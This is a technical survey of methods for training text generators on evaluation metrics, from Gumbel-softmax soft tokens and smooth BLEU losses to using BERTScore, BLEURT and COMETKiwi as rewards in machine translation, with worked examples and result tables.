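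The standard setting was a temperature of 0.1 with mixtures of at most five words. When Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.25 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training collapsed. It also collapsed when they kept the temperature at 0.1 but stopped excluding the least probable words, by raising the cumulative probability of the candidates from 0.95 to 1.0. For two equally likely words, the lower-weighted word gets more than 5% of the weight in 15% of draws at a temperature of 0.1 and in 35% at 0.25, which is still far less mixing than at a temperature of 1.

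In both failed runs, the KL divergence from the starting model rose much further than in the standard run. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the soft tokens had moved outside the region of embedding space that the model had encountered in pretraining. They thought numerical precision was an unlikely cause, because the divergence between successive versions of the model stayed below 0.00001. Nobody measured how far the soft tokens lay from real embeddings, so the explanation remains an inference. One point in its favour is that the bias of a relaxed score cannot have caused the collapse, because no gradient passed through a metric in these runs.

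Before training, soft inputs at a temperature of 0.5 lowered the three models' average accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points compared with ordinary reasoning. The damage seems to arise when training repeatedly adjusts a model on soft inputs, over reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens. Nel's straight-through runs remained stable at temperatures near 2, where the soft tokens are very mixed. The obvious difference is that the generator never received those tokens as input. For a pretrained model, this is a strong argument for straight-through words, or for a very low temperature if the inputs must be soft.

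### REBAR and RELAX: a relaxation as a baseline

A relaxation can also improve a policy gradient without adding bias, as in REBAR (Tucker and colleagues, 2017) and RELAX (Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018). Both use a control variate, a quantity that rises and falls with the noisy estimate and whose average the program can correct for. The simplest control variate is an ordinary baseline, which cannot depend on the sampled word, but REBAR uses a control variate that does.

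For a single word, let $z = \log p + g$ be the noisy log-probabilities and $y$ the winning word. The program draws a second set of noisy values, $\tilde z$, in which $y$ also wins, by the same method that Gumbel-Rao uses. Writing $s_\tau$ for the softmax at temperature $\tau$, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \big[r(y) - r(s_\tau(\tilde z))\big]\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y) + \nabla r(s_\tau(z)) - \nabla r(s_\tau(\tilde z)).$$

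The first term is REINFORCE with the relaxed score of the same word as its baseline. The two scores are usually close, so the bracket is small and adds little noise. Because this baseline depends on $y$, it would bias the estimate on its own. The last two terms are ordinary backpropagated gradients that, on average, cancel this bias exactly at any temperature. A bad relaxation can therefore increase the variance, but it can't move the optimum as it did in the two-word example.

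REBAR evaluates the metric three times for each sample, twice on soft input, so it needs a differentiable metric. RELAX replaces the relaxed metric with a small neural network trained to minimize the variance of the estimate. The real metric then scores only the sampled word and needs no gradient, which would make RELAX suitable for BLEU or human ratings.

REBAR and RELAX are harder to apply to long text. A direct extension of REBAR has to generate two soft texts alongside the real one, and each feeds its own mixtures back into the generator. The soft texts will tend to drift away from the real one as they get longer, and a control variate is useful only while its score follows the real score. The program also has to store all this for backpropagation. The leave-one-out baseline needs only a few extra samples and their scores. Gu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Nel all trained their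 text generators without REBAR or RELAX, so their experiments don't show whether either method would still reduce variance over a text of a hundred words.

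## Relaxing the score: smooth versions of BLEU

Soft tokens and straight-through words let gradients pass through the generated text, but not through the metric. To train on BLEU by backpropagation, a developer must also make its counting smooth. This is fairly easy, but the gradient can still be a poor guide for training.

### Making each part of BLEU smooth

*A Differentiable BLEU Loss. Analysis and First Results* (Casas, Fonollosa and Costa-jussà, 2018) rewrites every step of BLEU and GLEU to make the scores differentiable. It represents each output word as a row of weights over the vocabulary, like a soft token, and each reference word as a row with a 1 for that word and 0 for every other word.

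| Part of BLEU | Ordinary version | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 | Inner product of the two rows |
| Matching n-grams | 1 if all $n$ words match | Product of the $n$ word matches |
| Counting | Number of matches | Sum of the partial matches |
| Clipping | Smaller of two counts | Smaller of two soft counts |
| Length | Words before the end marker | Sum of the weights on "not yet ended" |

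If the third output word has a 60% probability of being "is", 30% of being "sat" and 10% of being "volcano", it counts as 0.3 of a match with the reference word "sat". If the word before it counts as 0.9 of a match with "cat", the pair counts as 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of a match with "cat sat".

Clipping needs little change, because it takes the minimum of two counts, which has a usable slope except where the counts are equal. But BLEU clips each distinct n-gram once, so the program must not count a repeated n-gram twice. For each earlier n-gram in the same text, it multiplies the current n-gram's contribution by one minus the match between the two. The result is close to zero if the n-gram has already occurred.

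For the brevity penalty, the program computes a soft length by adding up the weights for whether the text is still going, where $\epsilon_i$ is again the weight on the end marker:

$$c = \sum_{t} \prod_{i \le t} (1 - \epsilon_i).$$

Suppose a six-word output has a weight of 0.05 on the end marker at every position. Its soft length is 5.0, so against a six-word reference the brevity penalty is about 0.83 instead of 1. The gradient lowers the end-marker weights, which directly trains the model to write longer outputs.

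The smooth scores agreed with a standard implementation to within 0.001 on real words, but on soft words the gap grew as the model became less certain. One reason is that a soft word does not fully match itself. The inner product of the 60/30/10 mixture with itself is only 0.46, so the program can't reliably detect repeated words.

### Why the outputs drift toward an average

Casas and colleagues first tried these losses on a very simple task, in which a table of logits with one row per position had to copy a single fixed reference. With smooth GLEU, the model copied the reference perfectly at a length of 10 and a vocabulary of 10,000, but the score fell sharply when the length rose to 50 or the vocabulary to 20,000. With smooth BLEU, the score never reached 40 out of 100. When they used the BLEU loss to train a recurrent network to reverse real sentences, its BLEU score stayed almost zero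 throughout training.

They attribute this to the smooth score comparing every output position with every reference word, since each comparison pulls the position toward that word. A position can't be "the", "cat" and "mat" at once, so it ends up as a mixture of the whole reference. They illustrated this by training two outputs to each match both bits of a two-bit reference, 0 and 1. Both outputs moved to 0.5.

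That illustration used cross-entropy, so it is an analogy and not a proof about BLEU. Longer n-grams do carry some information about order, since "cat sat" matches only where "cat" comes first. But an untrained model with a 10,000-word vocabulary gives each word a weight of about 1 in 10,000, so a typical single-word match contributes about 1 in 10,000 and a typical bigram match about 1 in 100 million. Nearly all of GLEU's early gradient therefore comes from single words, and that gradient is the same at every position. A larger vocabulary makes the imbalance worse, which fits the results.

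Pretraining with cross-entropy helps with this. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few words, so the longer n-grams contribute to the gradient from the first step. The left-to-right translation systems described below all started from a pretrained model.

### Copying the previous reference word

The second failure came from teacher forcing. Casas and colleagues trained a Transformer for English–German translation on the smooth GLEU loss, giving it the preceding reference words as input. The model quickly learned to output the reference word it had just received, so it scored very well in training but very poorly in testing.

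Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". A model that repeats its last input produces an arbitrary word followed by "the cat sat on the". That output matches 14 of the reference's 18 n-grams, for a GLEU of 0.78, although the model never used the source sentence. With a 30-word reference, the score would be 0.96. The score is high because n-grams still match when the sentence is shifted by one place. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its target at each position is the next word.

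To fix this, Casas and colleagues switched to recurrent networks that read their own output during training, but the results were still poor, and training became harder in general. On the reversal task, ordinary cross-entropy gave almost perfect scores with teacher forcing but only about 40 BLEU without it.

A developer can also keep teacher forcing and remove the reward for copying. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) trains models to find paths through graphs by predicting a bag of words, an unordered collection of the words in the answer. The bag excludes words the model has already seen, so the model gains nothing by repeating them.

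### Probabilistic n-gram counts

Shao and colleagues changed less of BLEU. Their model writes a translation by greedy decoding, and the program compares real words with real words, as BLEU does. But each word counts only as much as the probability the model gave it. The count of an n-gram $g = (g_1, \dots, g_n)$ in the output $y$ is

$$\tilde C_y(g) = \sum_{t} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{g_i = y_{t+i}\}\; p_\theta(y_{t+i} \mid y_{<t+i}, x).$$

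The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is still a step function, but the words are fixed once the model has chosen them, and the gradient flows through the probabilities. The program still clips each soft count at the reference's count, and the precision is still the sum of the clipped counts divided by the sum of all the counts.

Suppose the output is "the cat is on the mat", with "is" at a probability of 0.4 and every other word at 0.9. The bigrams "the cat", "on the" and "the mat" each count $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and all three occur in the reference. The bigrams "cat is" and "is on" each count $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ and do not. The precision is therefore

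$$\tilde p_2 = \frac{3 \times 0.81}{3 \times 0.81 + 2 \times 0.36} = \frac{2.43}{3.15} = 0.77,$$

compared with 0.6 for ordinary counts.

| n | Ordinary precision | "is" at 0.4 | "is" at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the probability of "is" raises the first three precisions, so training makes "is" less likely. The fourth stays at zero because every four-word sequence in the output contains "is". Probabilistic counts don't solve BLEU's problem with single sentences, so a developer still has to smooth the precisions or leave out the longer n-grams. Bigram precision alone worked best. It raised average BLEU on four Chinese–English test sets from 34.61 to 36.11, while the probabilistic version of full BLEU reached 35.25.

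The gradient shows that "is" is a bad choice but not that "sat" is the right one, because only the chosen words appear in the formula. When training lowers the probability of "is", the softmax raises the logits of the other words in proportion to their current probabilities. If "was" has a probability of 0.3 and "sat" 0.1, the logit of "was" rises three times as much. Greedy decoding will then probably produce "was" next, and training will have to lower its probability too.

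A wrong word also affects the gradients for neighbouring words. In the example, the derivative of the bigram precision with respect to the probability of "is" is −0.44, which is correct. For "cat" it is −0.03, because a higher probability for "cat" strengthens the wrong bigram "cat is" as well as the correct bigram "the cat". The effect is small here, but the loss can slightly penalise a correct word because of the word next to it.

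The model can also raise this score without changing its translation. If the probability of "is" fell to 0.05 and no other word overtook it, the bigram precision would be 0.96 and the text would not change. On 100 sentence pairs, Shao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between their probabilistic GLEU and real GLEU, so the two usually move together. That was a single check on training sentences, so a developer should still track ordinary BLEU on held-out text.

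The brevity penalty uses the real length of the output, which is a constant in the backward pass, so it scales the gradient but does not train the model to write longer outputs. The bigram loss that worked best has no length penalty.

This construction largely avoids the pull toward an average, because each position receives a gradient only for the word chosen there. With greedy decoding, the model also never receives the reference as input. Shao and colleagues also tested teacher forcing, which still gained about 0.5 BLEU over the starting model, compared with nearly 1.5 for greedy decoding. Their loss also has the copying loophole, since a shifted reference would score highly. The loophole did no damage, probably because their pretrained model rarely chose the previous word, and the loss does not directly raise the probability of a word that is never chosen. Training took about three times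 as much computation as training with cross-entropy.

### A lower bound on expected BLEU

A loss can give "sat" credit before the model chooses it only by including the probabilities of words that are not in the output. *Differentiable lower bound for expected BLEU score* (Zhukov, Golikov and Kretov, 2017) does this by averaging over all the texts that could be drawn from the model's word probabilities, with the word at each position drawn independently.

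The difficulty is clipping. If the output contains "cat" twice and the reference contains it once, each "cat" earns half a match, so the credit at one position depends on the words at all the others. Zhukov and colleagues replaced the random number of other copies with its average. For single words, the expected credit $O_i$ at position $i$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[O_i] \;\ge\; \sum_{w} p_i(w)\, \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{C_{\text{ref}}(w)}{1 + \sum_{k \ne i} p_k(w)}\right),$$

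where $p_i(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ at position $i$ and $C_{\text{ref}}(w)$ is its count in the reference.

Suppose two positions each have a probability of 0.5 for "cat", which occurs once in the reference. The true expected number of matches is 0.75, the probability that "cat" appears at least once. The formula gives $0.5 \times 1/1.5$ for each position, or 0.67 in total. When one word has probability 1 at every position, the bound for a single n-gram length is exact.

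The proof assumes that no word occurs twice in the reference, so it doesn't cover a reference such as "the cat sat on the mat". Suppose the reference contains "the" twice, one output position contains "the", and two others each have a 0.5 probability of containing it. The first position's true average credit is then 0.92, but the formula gives 1, so it is no longer a lower bound.

The bound for full BLEU is much weaker. Combining the four n-gram lengths gives

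$$\mathbb{E}[\text{BLEU}] \;\ge\; \prod_{n=1}^{4} \big(\mathbb{E}[p_n]\big)^{1/4} - 1.$$

The product can't exceed one, so this lower bound on BLEU is never above zero. Since BLEU can't be negative, raising the bound guarantees nothing about the score. Zhukov and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too coarse. Their formula also leaves out the brevity penalty.

The gradient now reaches "sat" at the third position even when the model gives "is" a higher probability. But it also reaches "sat" at every other position, which makes the pull toward an average more likely. When Casas and colleagues ran the released code on the copying task, its scores also dropped sharply with longer sequences and larger vocabularies.

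It did better on pretrained translation models. The table shows BLEU on two German–English datasets, with 0.2 million and 4.5 million training pairs.

| Dataset and decoding | Cross-entropy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Small, greedy | 26.60 | 27.83 |
| Small, beam of five | 27.56 | 28.10 |
| Large, greedy | 17.12 | 18.65 |
| Large, beam of five | 19.23 | 19.03 |

On the larger dataset, the new training loss raised the score by 1.5 points with greedy decoding but lowered it slightly with beam search. The loss may have mainly taught the model to avoid poor greedy choices, which beam search can largely correct anyway. Anyone who deploys with beam search should therefore measure the gain that way too.

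A later variant by Wang and colleagues, DEBLEU, uses nearly the same approximation but restores the brevity penalty. It feeds the generator soft tokens from Gumbel-softmax. Liu (2019), in *Optimizing BLEU Scores for Improving Text Generation*, explains that errors accumulated and made training unstable. Wang and colleagues responded with "teacher masks". The model first alternates between two of its own soft words and two reference words, and the share of reference words then falls to zero. In Liu's replication, BLEU rose from 22.78 to 24.12 for German–English and from 38.13 to 39.65 for English–French. The schedule needs tuning for each dataset. For English–French, progress stopped after the switch from two soft words in a row to eight.

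### The bag-of-n-grams difference for parallel models

Zhukov and colleagues treated the positions as independent to make the average tractable. In a left-to-right model this is an approximation, because each word changes the probabilities of the next. Some translation models, called non-autoregressive, emit all their words in parallel to save time. In the basic version the positions really are independent once the source is given, and the expected count of an n-gram is exactly

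$$\bar C(g) = \sum_{t} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_{t+i}(g_i).$$

The bag-of-n-grams objective, which Shao's group developed for these models, compares the expected counts with the reference's counts and adds up the differences. There are far too many possible n-grams to check one by one, but this isn't necessary. If the output and the reference both have $T$ words,

$$\sum_g \big|\bar C(g) - C_{\text{ref}}(g)\big| = 2(T - n + 1) - 2\sum_{g \in \text{ref}} \min\big(\bar C(g),\, C_{\text{ref}}(g)\big),$$

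so the program only has to compute the n-grams that occur in the reference. It needs no sampling and the gradient has no sampling variance.

Parallel models need such a loss more than other models do. Suppose half the training data translates a greeting as "good evening" and the other half as "hello there". Cross-entropy is lowest when the first word is "good" or "hello" with equal probability and the second is "evening" or "there" with equal probability. A parallel model that draws each word independently then writes "good there" or "hello evening" half the time. With $a$ as the probability of "good" and $b$ as that of "evening", the expected bigram match is

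$$\tfrac12 ab + \tfrac12 (1-a)(1-b).$$

This is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and it rises to 0.5 when the model always writes "good evening" or always "hello there". Once the model leans slightly toward one translation, training strengthens that preference. Single-word counts wouldn't do this, so the objective needs bigrams or longer sequences to keep neighbouring words consistent. Parallel models, at least in the basic version, also have no reference words in their input, so they can't copy them.

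The expected counts are exact, but the loss is not expected BLEU. In the example with two positions at 0.5 for "cat", the expected count is 1. This counts as a perfect match under the loss, although a quarter of sampled outputs contain no "cat" and a quarter contain two. The loss also omits BLEU's geometric mean over four n-gram lengths and its brevity penalty, and it doesn't distinguish between orderings with the same n-grams. The missing penalty matters less when the model fixes the output length before it chooses the words.

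### The edit-invariant sequence loss

*Don't Take It Literally* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) starts from cross-entropy instead of BLEU. For each n-gram in the reference, its edit-invariant sequence loss averages the negative log-probability of finding that n-gram over all positions in the output. This average is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the n-gram's expected count. If $n$ is the length of the reference and the output has the same length, the n-gram fits at only one position and the loss equals cross-entropy.

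The plain average has the fault that Casas and colleagues identified. A log-probability is very low wherever a word is unlikely, so the optimum makes every reference word moderately likely at every position. For single words and the reference "the cat sat on the mat", it gives "the" a probability of 1/3 and each other word 1/6 at all six positions. Liu and colleagues report that training can collapse in this way.

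Their remedy is to weight the positions. With $g_{i,k}$ as the probability of the reference's $i$-th n-gram at position $k$, the loss becomes

$$L_i = -\sum_k q_{i,k} \log g_{i,k},$$

where the weights $q_{i,k}$ come from a Gumbel-softmax over the positions. If "sat" has a probability of 0.35 at the third position and 0.01 at the other five, the third position gets 88% of the weight at a temperature of 1 without noise. Training then mostly raises the probability of "sat" there. The noise occasionally shifts the weight elsewhere, so an early mistake about the position isn't permanent.

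This loss identifies the replacement word, unlike Shao and colleagues' counts, and also favours one place to put it, unlike the lower bound. During training, a left-to-right model takes its own sampled words as input, so it can't copy the reference. A single convolution computes all the log-probabilities and adds little to the time cross-entropy takes. For left-to-right models the result is approximate, because the program conditions on the words the model generated instead of the earlier words of the n-gram.

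The loss keeps less of BLEU than the others do, with no clipping, brevity penalty or precision. Like recall, it measures whether the reference's n-grams appear somewhere in the output, and it doesn't directly penalise extra words around them.

That tolerance is useful when the references are poor. Liu and colleagues shuffled, repeated and blanked out words in the training references of a small German–English dataset. When more than about 30% of the words had each kind of damage, models trained with cross-entropy or a policy gradient failed completely, but models trained with the edit-invariant loss still achieved high BLEU on clean test data. Shorter n-grams mattered more as the damage increased. With clean references and a left-to-right model, there is less reason to expect an advantage.

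The edit-invariant loss also helped parallel models. On English–German, one such model scored 17.12 BLEU with cross-entropy and 23.05 with the edit-invariant loss. The advantage shrank when the model could revise its output over many passes.

Other losses for parallel models choose a single alignment instead of spreading weight over positions. *Aligned Cross Entropy for Non Autoregressive Machine Translation* (Ghazvininejad, Zettlemoyer and colleagues) computes cross-entropy along the best alignment that keeps the words in order, and gained 5 BLEU points on English–German. *ngram-OaXE* (2022) computes the loss for the best ordering of the reference's n-grams. Both avoid the average because each output position has one target, but neither is designed to approximate BLEU.

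### Smooth n-gram losses in recent work

These losses still fit parallel generation best. *A Non-autoregressive Generation Framework for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2024) trains a speech translator on the F1 score of expected bigram counts, both for text and for the discrete sound units of its speech output. The paper uses this loss because cross-entropy training made its parallel model worse.

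Diffusion language models, which fill in several masked words at a time, have revived the underlying problem. *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that their usual loss trains each position separately and does not ensure that words chosen at the same time fit together. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a word-by-word loss leads to "I is", while a loss on the whole sequence leads to "I am". Like the bigram objective in the greeting example, that sequence loss rewards the model for committing to one consistent output, though it doesn't count n-grams.

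Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* also uses an order-free target, this time in pretraining. The model predicts the next $s$ tokens as an unordered bag, and the loss is the average cross-entropy over them. The ideal prediction gives each of the $s$ tokens an equal share of the probability. The same kind of average ruined the copying experiment, but here it is intentional, and the model doesn't have to produce a finished text from it.

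Researchers who want to train on BLEU itself now often use it as a reward, without smoothing its n-gram counts. Chang and colleagues did so for instruction following, and *RVLF* (2025) uses a weighted sum of BLEU and ROUGE with GRPO to translate sign language. *DTO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite stories by backpropagating through the metric, but it replaces BLEU with BARTScore, a neural metric, and gives it expected embeddings as input.

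## Training on BERTScore and learned metrics

BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET are differentiable networks, unlike BLEU, so developers can either backpropagate through the metric into soft tokens or treat it as a black box, scoring finished texts and passing only the score to a policy gradient or minimum risk training. Backpropagation gives a separate gradient for every word, but it needs the metric's weights, a shared vocabulary and more memory. The black-box method works with any metric, even one behind a commercial service, but it needs several texts per input or a good baseline. Researchers have mostly used the black-box method, including with differentiable metrics.

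### Backpropagating through BERTScore

In BERTTune, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues backpropagated through BERTScore. They trained a translation Transformer with 79 million parameters on cross-entropy until it stopped improving, then fine-tuned it with the negative of BERTScore's $F_1$ as the loss, keeping BERT's weights fixed. The translator used BERT's vocabulary from the start, so every soft token could be a mixture of BERT's input embeddings.

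They tried three kinds of soft token. The first, called "dense", is the expected embedding. The second replaces the softmax with sparsemax, which picks the probability distribution closest to the logits and sets many of the probabilities to exactly zero. The third uses a Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 0.1. In the cat example, where "is", "sat" and "volcano" have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, sparsemax gives 85%, 15% and 0%.

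Sparsemax gives no gradient to words with zero weight, which is a drawback for training. When the top word's logit leads the runner-up's by 1 or more, meaning its softmax probability is at least about 2.7 times as high, it takes all the weight and that position has no gradient at all. Trained translation models often favor their first choice by at least that much.

The data came from IWSLT 2014, a collection of translated talks, with 141,000 to 172,000 training sentences per language pair. The table shows test-set BLEU and BERTScore with beam search, averaged over three runs.

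| Training | German–English | Chinese–English | English–Turkish | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 33.61 / 77.56 | 18.28 / 68.04 | 17.68 / 76.55 | 37.80 / 79.31 |
| Dense | 33.58 / 77.90 | 18.53 / 68.53 | 17.81 / 76.57 | 37.36 / 79.30 |
| Sparsemax | 33.39 / 77.88 | 18.09 / 68.48 | 17.52 / 76.55 | 37.70 / 79.27 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 33.97 / 78.32 | 18.39 / 68.45 | 18.26 / 76.75 | 37.96 / 79.33 |

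The largest gains were 0.58 BLEU points for English–Turkish and 0.76 BERTScore points for German–English, both with Gumbel-softmax. Sparsemax lowered BLEU on all four language pairs. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues suggest that Gumbel-softmax did best because its noise made the model explore other words. But a temperature of 0.1 also brings the soft tokens much closer to real words, and the experiment did not include a sharpened softmax without noise, so it can't separate the two explanations.

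BERTTune used teacher forcing throughout, so BERTScore never scored text that the model had generated on its own. This let the model compute all the soft tokens in one parallel pass, and a single GPU with 16 GB of memory was enough for training. But the model couldn't learn from this loss how to recover from its own mistakes or stop at the right length. The loss also has the copying loophole described for smooth GLEU, because BERTScore can match a word to any word in the other sentence, regardless of position.

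On the German–English validation set, BERTScore rose quickly in the first epoch, peaked early in the second and was back at its starting level by the fourth. BLEU fell on the same sentences while BERTScore was rising, but on the test set the Gumbel-softmax model improved on both metrics. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues attribute the later decline in BERTScore to overfitting, though the difference between teacher-forced training and free decoding may have contributed. A developer who repeats the experiment should score freely decoded text several times per epoch and keep the best checkpoint.

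### Semantic similarity and BLEURT as black boxes

Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, built a metric specifically for training. Their encoder $g$ averages the embeddings of a sentence's word pieces. They trained it on 16.8 million pairs of paraphrases, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors. The score of a translation $h$ against a reference $r$, called SimiLe, is

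$$\text{SimiLe}(r,h) = \text{LP}^{0.25}\cos\big(g(r), g(h)\big), \qquad \text{LP} = \exp\!\left(1 - \frac{\max(|r|,|h|)}{\min(|r|,|h|)}\right).$$

The length penalty LP is included because without it the model learned to write long sentences with repeated words. The penalty is mild, taking about 5% off the score of a translation that is 20% longer than the reference.

SimiLe is differentiable, but Wieting and colleagues used it as a black box in minimum risk training. For each source sentence they took eight candidate translations from beam search, left the reference out of the candidates, and mixed in cross-entropy with a weight of 0.2 to 0.4. They trained other models the same way on smoothed BLEU. Translators rated 200 outputs per language from 0 to 5 on how well they conveyed the reference's meaning. In the table, CE stands for cross-entropy training alone.

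| Into English from | BLEU: CE | BLEU reward | SimiLe reward | Human rating: CE | BLEU reward | SimiLe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 | 27.92 | 28.56 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.38 | 17.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.97 | 18.44 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.10 | 15.47 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Training on SimiLe raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did for all four languages. One reason may be that SimiLe distinguishes candidates that BLEU scores the same. Among pairs of translations from the same list of eight, SimiLe gave different scores to 99.0% and smoothed BLEU to 85.1%. Translations of numbers and nouns improved most, which fits a metric that averages word vectors, since these words carry much of the meaning.

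The human ratings are less clear. All the systems were weak, with average ratings close to 1 ("the topic is the same but the meaning is different"). The gain over cross-entropy was statistically significant only for Russian. For Turkish, the SimiLe model had the highest BLEU, but it got the lowest human rating because it often repeated itself. Wieting and colleagues suspect that the metric needs a starting model of some minimum quality.

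Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, used BLEURT as the reward. Memory was the obstacle, because both the translator and the metric were large for the time. They therefore replaced minimum risk training with a loss that needs the translator's gradients for only two texts. The program generates ten translations by beam search, and BLEURT picks the best, $y^+$, and the worst, $y^-$. With $s$ as the translator's own score for a text, the loss is

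$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - s(y^+) + s(y^-)\big), \qquad m = \alpha\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big).$$

The loss is zero once the translation model scores the better text above the worse one by a margin proportional to their difference in reward. An earlier version penalised the model's highest-scoring candidate instead of the worst one. This made training unstable, because the highest-scoring candidate was often quite good, and lowering its score could leave a worse text ranked first.

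The next table gives each model's BLEU on the test sets, followed by its BLEURT. The BLEU used as a reward was smoothed.

| Into English from | BLEU: CE | BLEU reward | BLEURT reward | BLEURT: CE | BLEU reward | BLEURT reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
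| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

When BLEURT was the reward, it rose on all four language pairs. BLEU fell on three of them, including a drop of eight points for Japanese–English, where training changed about 12 words per sentence on average.

Shu and colleagues argue that the translations really improved. They read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen, and judged 25 to be better than before and 5 worse. Their evaluation with crowd workers gives weaker support. Across three language pairs, the workers preferred the BLEURT model's coverage of the source in 23% of cases and the original model's in 17%. For adequacy (accuracy of content), the figures were 24% and 22%. With 50 sentences per language pair, these gaps are only a few sentences. For Japanese–English, where BLEU fell a lot, the workers preferred the original model's adequacy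 slightly more often, 29% to 26%.

### Reasoning translators and mixed rewards

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they translate. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models to do this on 13,130 Chinese–English sentence pairs. They sampled eight outputs per input and gave a reward of −3 to any output in the wrong format. Any other output received 1 plus a metric score for the translation alone. The metric was BLEU, the quality-estimation model COMETKiwi, or the sum of the two. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on BLEU, COMETKiwi and XCOMET, a related learned metric that, unlike COMETKiwi, uses references.

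| Reward | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.23 / 68.27 / 84.99 | 31.14 / 63.38 / 69.83 |
| BLEU | 23.56 / 65.35 / 82.12 | 40.11 / 64.57 / 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 16.62 / 71.66 / 86.07 | 23.07 / 72.07 / 79.37 |
| Sum of both | 23.98 / 70.81 / 86.17 | 40.97 / 69.43 / 76.36 |

Training on BLEU or COMETKiwi alone raised that metric and usually lowered the other. BLEU fell by eight points for English–Chinese when COMETKiwi was the reward, and both COMETKiwi and XCOMET fell for Chinese–English when BLEU was the reward. XCOMET is only partly independent evidence, since it comes from the same family of models as COMETKiwi.

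Training on the sum raised all three metrics and produced higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone. The same happened in both directions with the 3-billion-parameter model. As with SimiLe, this is probably because the neural metric still separates good samples from bad ones when their BLEU scores are nearly the same.

The reasoning itself contributed little. A version trained to translate directly scored 69.62 on COMETKiwi for English–Chinese, compared with 69.43 for the version with reasoning and 67.25 for supervised training on the reference translations.

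Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, also found that BLEU fell quickly when the reward was a learned metric alone, and that rewarding BLEU plus COMET raised both. They first trained their models on 7,000 reasoning examples, with short reasoning for easy sentences and longer reasoning for hard ones, then ran GRPO on 20,000 sentences with 16 samples each. They measured quality by averaging BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi. On familiar domains, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.27, compared with 65.52 for supervised training on parallel text. On new domains the gap was wider, with scores of 66.25 and 63.58. The model also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 (66.05) on familiar domains, but it had the advantage of being trained on two of the three metrics in that average.

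The pattern extends to other tasks. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR as rewards for answering spoken questions. Each reward gave the best score on its own metric, usually with somewhat lower scores on the others, and BLEU gave the best average. *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a reward based on chrF, which counts shared character sequences, improved COMET more than a BLEU reward did.

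Some production systems combine even more signals. The reward in the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) includes XCOMET, a large language model's assessment, overlap with the reference on key terms, and a repetition penalty.

### Score range and saturation

Learned metrics give scores in widely different ranges. BLEURT's last layer is unbounded, and Shu and colleagues measured a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.48 on ordinary translations. This makes percentage gains meaningless. For example, the Russian–English improvement from 0.086 to 0.155 is an 80% gain, but only about a seventh of a standard deviation.

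BERTScore values fall in a small part of the metric's range. In one example from Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, the reference mentions "national statistics". A translation that got this right scored 72.36, and one that had "world record" instead scored 72.10. BLEU was zero for both, so BERTScore was the more useful reward, but harmless differences in wording can easily outweigh a gap of 0.26 points.

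GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the range of a single reward doesn't matter, but range does matter when a program adds rewards together. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), which trains models to translate legal texts, chose chrF as its quality reward because it lies between 0 and 1. That range is convenient when there is also a format reward, but two metrics with the same nominal range can still affect their sum very differently. Suppose BLEU varies among the samples for one input with a standard deviation of 0.10 and COMETKiwi with 0.02. If they vary independently, BLEU accounts for 96% of the variance of their sum, so training follows BLEU almost entirely. To give both equal influence, a developer can divide each by its typical within-group spread before adding them, whereas Feng and colleagues added theirs unweighted.

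Saturation is a separate problem for metrics that end in a sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such metric, PrefBERT, for scoring long answers. The slope of the sigmoid at a score of $r$ is $r(1-r)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.05 at 0.95. Backpropagating through the metric therefore gives a gradient about five times weaker for good texts than for middling ones, so it may be better to use the value before the sigmoid.

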